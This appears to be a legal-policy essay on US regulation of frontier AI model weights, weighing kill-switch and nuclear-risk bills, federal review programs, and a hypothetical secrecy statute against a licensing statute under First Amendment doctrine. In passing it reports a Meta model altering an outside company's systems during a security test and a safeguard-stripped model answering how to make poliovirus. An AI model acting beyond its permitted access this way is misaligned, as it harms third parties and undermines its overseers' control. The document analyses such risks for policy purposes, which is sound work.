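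Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The criticism is fair for hosted models if the draft would displace export controls, because the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's own models in June by sending a letter, without involving a judge. It is less convincing for open weights, because the export rules exclude most published material. A court-ordered block could therefore give the government a power over publication that it may not have now.

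After safety advocates criticized the draft, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of it. In June, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares that plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. However, a regulator can ground a faulty aircraft after it enters service but cannot reverse the publication of weights.

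The AI Kill Switch Act has the same difficulty. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that officials consider too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to maintain the technical means to do so. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, puts the penalty for ignoring an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. If the duty extended to copies that other people run, no open developer could comply, and the act would in practice forbid open releases, as Nobel and colleagues thought California's Senate Bill 1047 would have done.

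### A bill about nuclear risk

Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs have also sponsored a bill that uses terms from the Atomic Energy Act. Under the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act, scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories would test the largest models for nuclear risks. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reported that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating Restricted Data, a model scheming about nuclear weapons or facilities, and a foreign adversary gaining unauthorized access to such a system.

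The definition somewhat supports Zhang and Henderson's view that a model's answer can be Restricted Data. It gives less support to their claim that the weights may be born secret, because the incident it defines occurs when the model generates the data rather than when training stores it. The bill has also not passed, so it does not change the older statute.

Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told the newspaper that the testing was research and was "not putting guardrails" on AI. That may understate the effect on a company that plans to publish weights. A warning from a national laboratory could give the company the "reason to believe" that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The Energy Department could then classify the information and ask for an injunction, without any new power to block models.

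When warning a company, the laboratories could not tell its uncleared engineers which answer was correct without disclosing the secret they were trying to protect. They could say only that the model had produced something restricted, so the engineers would have to retrain it without knowing what to remove.

### The review program that leaves out open models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June 2026, shortly before the Commerce Department sent its letter about Anthropic's models. The order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The administration then wrote a framework for the reviews but had not released it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

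The program reportedly excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the apparent exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. They had opposed a ban on Chinese models. MacCarthy also thinks a ban would be a mistake, but he sees no reason to exempt open models from testing. He points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would not need a review under the reported exclusion.

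To the objection that users can strip an open model's safeguards, sometimes in minutes, MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards. This is true, but the operator of a closed model can still respond. A better argument for reviewing open models is that officials can test them with the safeguards already removed. When a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus, it answered, which officials would have missed if they had tested the model only with its safeguards in place.

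The exclusion of open models could also hurt the government in court. If officials later tried to stop a company from publishing weights, the company would ask why they had reviewed closed models for months but not open ones, and would suggest that preventing danger was not the real motive. The government could answer that it had changed its mind as models improved, and Congress could say the same of a new statute, but neither answer would explain why the government started with closed models, which are easier to control.

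If the program did extend to open models, it could face a First Amendment challenge even though it is called voluntary. MacCarthy describes it as "voluntary in name only," because a company that refuses may face export controls. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Although the commission had no power to ban books, the Supreme Court found an unlawful system of prior restraint, because distributors did not regard the notices as mere advice. If weights are speech, a developer who delayed publishing them because officials hinted at an export order could make a similar argument.

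The administration tightened its approach further in early December, when the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put current practice into law. A statute's standards would at least have to be public, while the framework is unpublished.

### Safeguards without an answer on speech

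Courts may take years to decide whether weights are speech, and Congress may want to act sooner. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that the answer is unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should still include First Amendment protections.

Including deadlines and court review seems wise, mainly because leaving them out is the riskier mistake. Without them, a court that decides weights are speech may strike down the whole system just when the government needs to use it. If Congress includes them and judges later decide that weights are not speech, officials will only have done some unnecessary work. Clear standards and prompt decisions would also help developers, even those who don't care about the constitutional question.

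One drawback of these protections is that a strict deadline may force officials to decide before they understand a model. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal regulation would require an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan objects that such a requirement is only as strong as the office's staffing. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model even if it finished on time, but a law that allowed blocking would also have to specify whether the developer could release the model once the deadline passed.

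### Two statutes and one model

Suppose Congress is choosing between two laws, and a company that has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations wants to publish the weights.

The first law makes a model's weights secret as soon as its training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who gives the weights to an unauthorized person commits a crime, unless the Secretary of Energy has released them. The law applies even if nobody has tested the model or shown that it is dangerous.

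The second law is a licensing statute that uses the same threshold, but only to decide which models the government tests. The testing office has 30 days, and if it misses the deadline, the company may publish. The company needs a license only if the tests show that the model has a listed dangerous ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and is clearly better at it than any model already published. To refuse the license, the government must sue within seven days and prove its case, and the judge must rule within 21 days. An order blocking publication lasts at most 90 days. The company may share the weights at any time with researchers who agree not to pass them on.

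#### Are the weights speech?

A court might rule differently on the two laws even though the file is the same, because the Third Circuit's test for code depends on the particular use that a law restricts. The secrecy statute would make it a crime for a scientist to send the weights to a colleague who wanted to check an experiment, which is about the most expressive use of weights. The licensing statute would not restrict that exchange.

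A scientist would therefore have a good chance of persuading a court that the secrecy statute restricts her speech. The company would have a weaker claim against either law, because most people who download its model would simply use it. If a court rejected that claim, it would apply at most rational-basis review, and both laws would probably survive as applied to the company.

Salib and colleagues argued in Lawfare that the government may restrict weights because of what they do. That reasoning fits the licensing statute, which depends on a model's measured ability, but it fits the secrecy statute poorly because that law restricts a harmless translation model on the same terms as one that can attack a power grid.

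The remaining steps assume that the court finds enough expression in the company's release for the First Amendment to apply.

#### Which level of scrutiny?

The secrecy statute looks content-neutral because it covers models based on a count of computer operations, regardless of what they can output. The company would answer that Congress makes things secret to stop people from learning them. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that looks neutral is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of speech. The government would therefore have to justify the statute as a limit on what the file does, which would be harder because the statute calls the file a secret. A court might still accept that justification and apply intermediate scrutiny.

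The level of scrutiny a court would apply to the licensing statute would depend on which ability the statute tests for. Judge Tatel's reasoning in *Green* supports treating a rule based on a hacking test as content-neutral. A rule based on a test of weapons knowledge depends on the content of the model's answers, so the company would have a much better argument for strict scrutiny.

Congress should therefore put hacking and weapons knowledge in separate provisions, each able to stand if a court strikes down the other. If a single list covered both, a court might refuse to separate them, as the *Bernstein* panel refused to do with the encryption rules.

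#### Would either law be an unlawful prior restraint?

The secrecy statute would have great difficulty here. It bars the company from disclosing the weights before any official has looked at the model, and it provides no deadline for a decision and no decision the company could appeal. Even the Supreme Court's more lenient rule for park permits requires adequate standards to guide officials, and this statute gives the Secretary none.

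The government would rely on *The Progressive*, but in that case Judge Warren examined the article before he blocked its publication. Under the secrecy statute, a prosecutor would need to prove only how much computing power the training used. Congress's authorization would not make up for the lack of evidence of harm.

The licensing statute is also a prior restraint, and the company could fairly complain that it would delay even a harmless model by up to 30 days. But the statute would meet the procedural rules of *Freedman v. Maryland*, which require the hold to be short, the ruling to be prompt, and the government to go to court and carry the burden of proof.

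Those procedures might not be enough. The film board in *Freedman* was looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so a judge could decide whether a film fell into that category. No court has held that a dangerous model's weights are similarly unprotected. Even if the government proves that the model broke into the practice network in eight out of ten attempts, the judge still has to decide whether that justifies suppressing protected speech. Under Stewart's test it probably doesn't, because breaking into a practice network doesn't make a real attack certain. If the court treats the law as a limit on function, as in the DVD case, the same evidence may well be enough.

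The licensing statute thus needs a legal standard as well as good procedures. Congress could require the judge to weigh the measured danger, what other published models can already do, and what the public would lose while the order is in force. A judge who applied the Pentagon Papers test would still require a stronger showing from the government.

#### Does the law fit the danger?

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to check but fits the danger poorly. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run as roughly six times the number of weights, multiplied by the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about

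6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about one-sixteenth of the threshold. The secrecy statute would ignore it even if its developer had trained it for attacks on computer networks. Specialized biological models can be much smaller still.

A company could also exploit the threshold. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and the law would let a company publish one saved just before the run reached 10²⁶ operations. The company would have to keep secret an almost identical copy saved a few minutes later. Congress could discourage this by lowering the threshold, but then the statute would cover even more harmless models.

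The secrecy statute's greater problem is that it would stop a great deal of lawful activity, even when a model only matches what people can already download. The licensing statute is the best evidence that the secrecy statute burdens substantially more speech than necessary, because licensing would stop the dangerous models after a month of testing and allow the release of the others.

The licensing statute has a different weakness. It depends on good measurements, and Khan warns that the field lacks agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and weapons capabilities. Officials could miss an ability that users later drew out by retraining the model, or treat a good score on an artificial exercise as proof of real-world danger. The company's experts would contest every such choice. A judge might defer to the government on what a foreign army or a terrorist could do with the model, but should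 be slower to defer on whether the test was valid.

The law could reduce these errors by requiring officials to test the model with its safeguards removed and after a reasonable attempt to retrain it for harm. The results would look worse for the company, but they would reflect what outsiders could do with the released weights. The government would also have to compare the model with published foreign models tested in the same way to show what the new release added.

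#### The calendar

The company would wait at most 58 days for a ruling: 30 for testing, seven for the government to sue and 21 for the court to decide. A full 90-day order would bring the total to 148 days, or nearly five months. That falls within the UK institute's estimate of the lag in hacking ability, so the order could give software companies time to repair flaws without lasting much longer than the danger it was meant to delay.

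An appeal would disrupt this timetable. If the judge ruled for the company and it published immediately, an appeal would come too late. The statute would need to pause publication for a short, fixed time after a ruling, perhaps ten days, so that the government could ask a higher court to step in. Without a fixed limit, the case could last for years, as Defense Distributed's did.

The company's lawyers would also need to see the evidence, but the test results might be secret, as the most important statements in Morland's case were. The law could provide for security clearances for the lawyers and an outside expert. Some unfairness would remain, because the engineers who knew the model best might still be unable to read the evidence.

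Five months would help least against a new pathogen, since a vaccine might take longer. The government would have to seek one order after another, and each would probably face strict scrutiny because the evidence for it came from reading the model's answers. The license would become an indefinite ban if judges kept granting the orders, but if they stopped, the company could publish the weights while the danger was much the same as on the first day.
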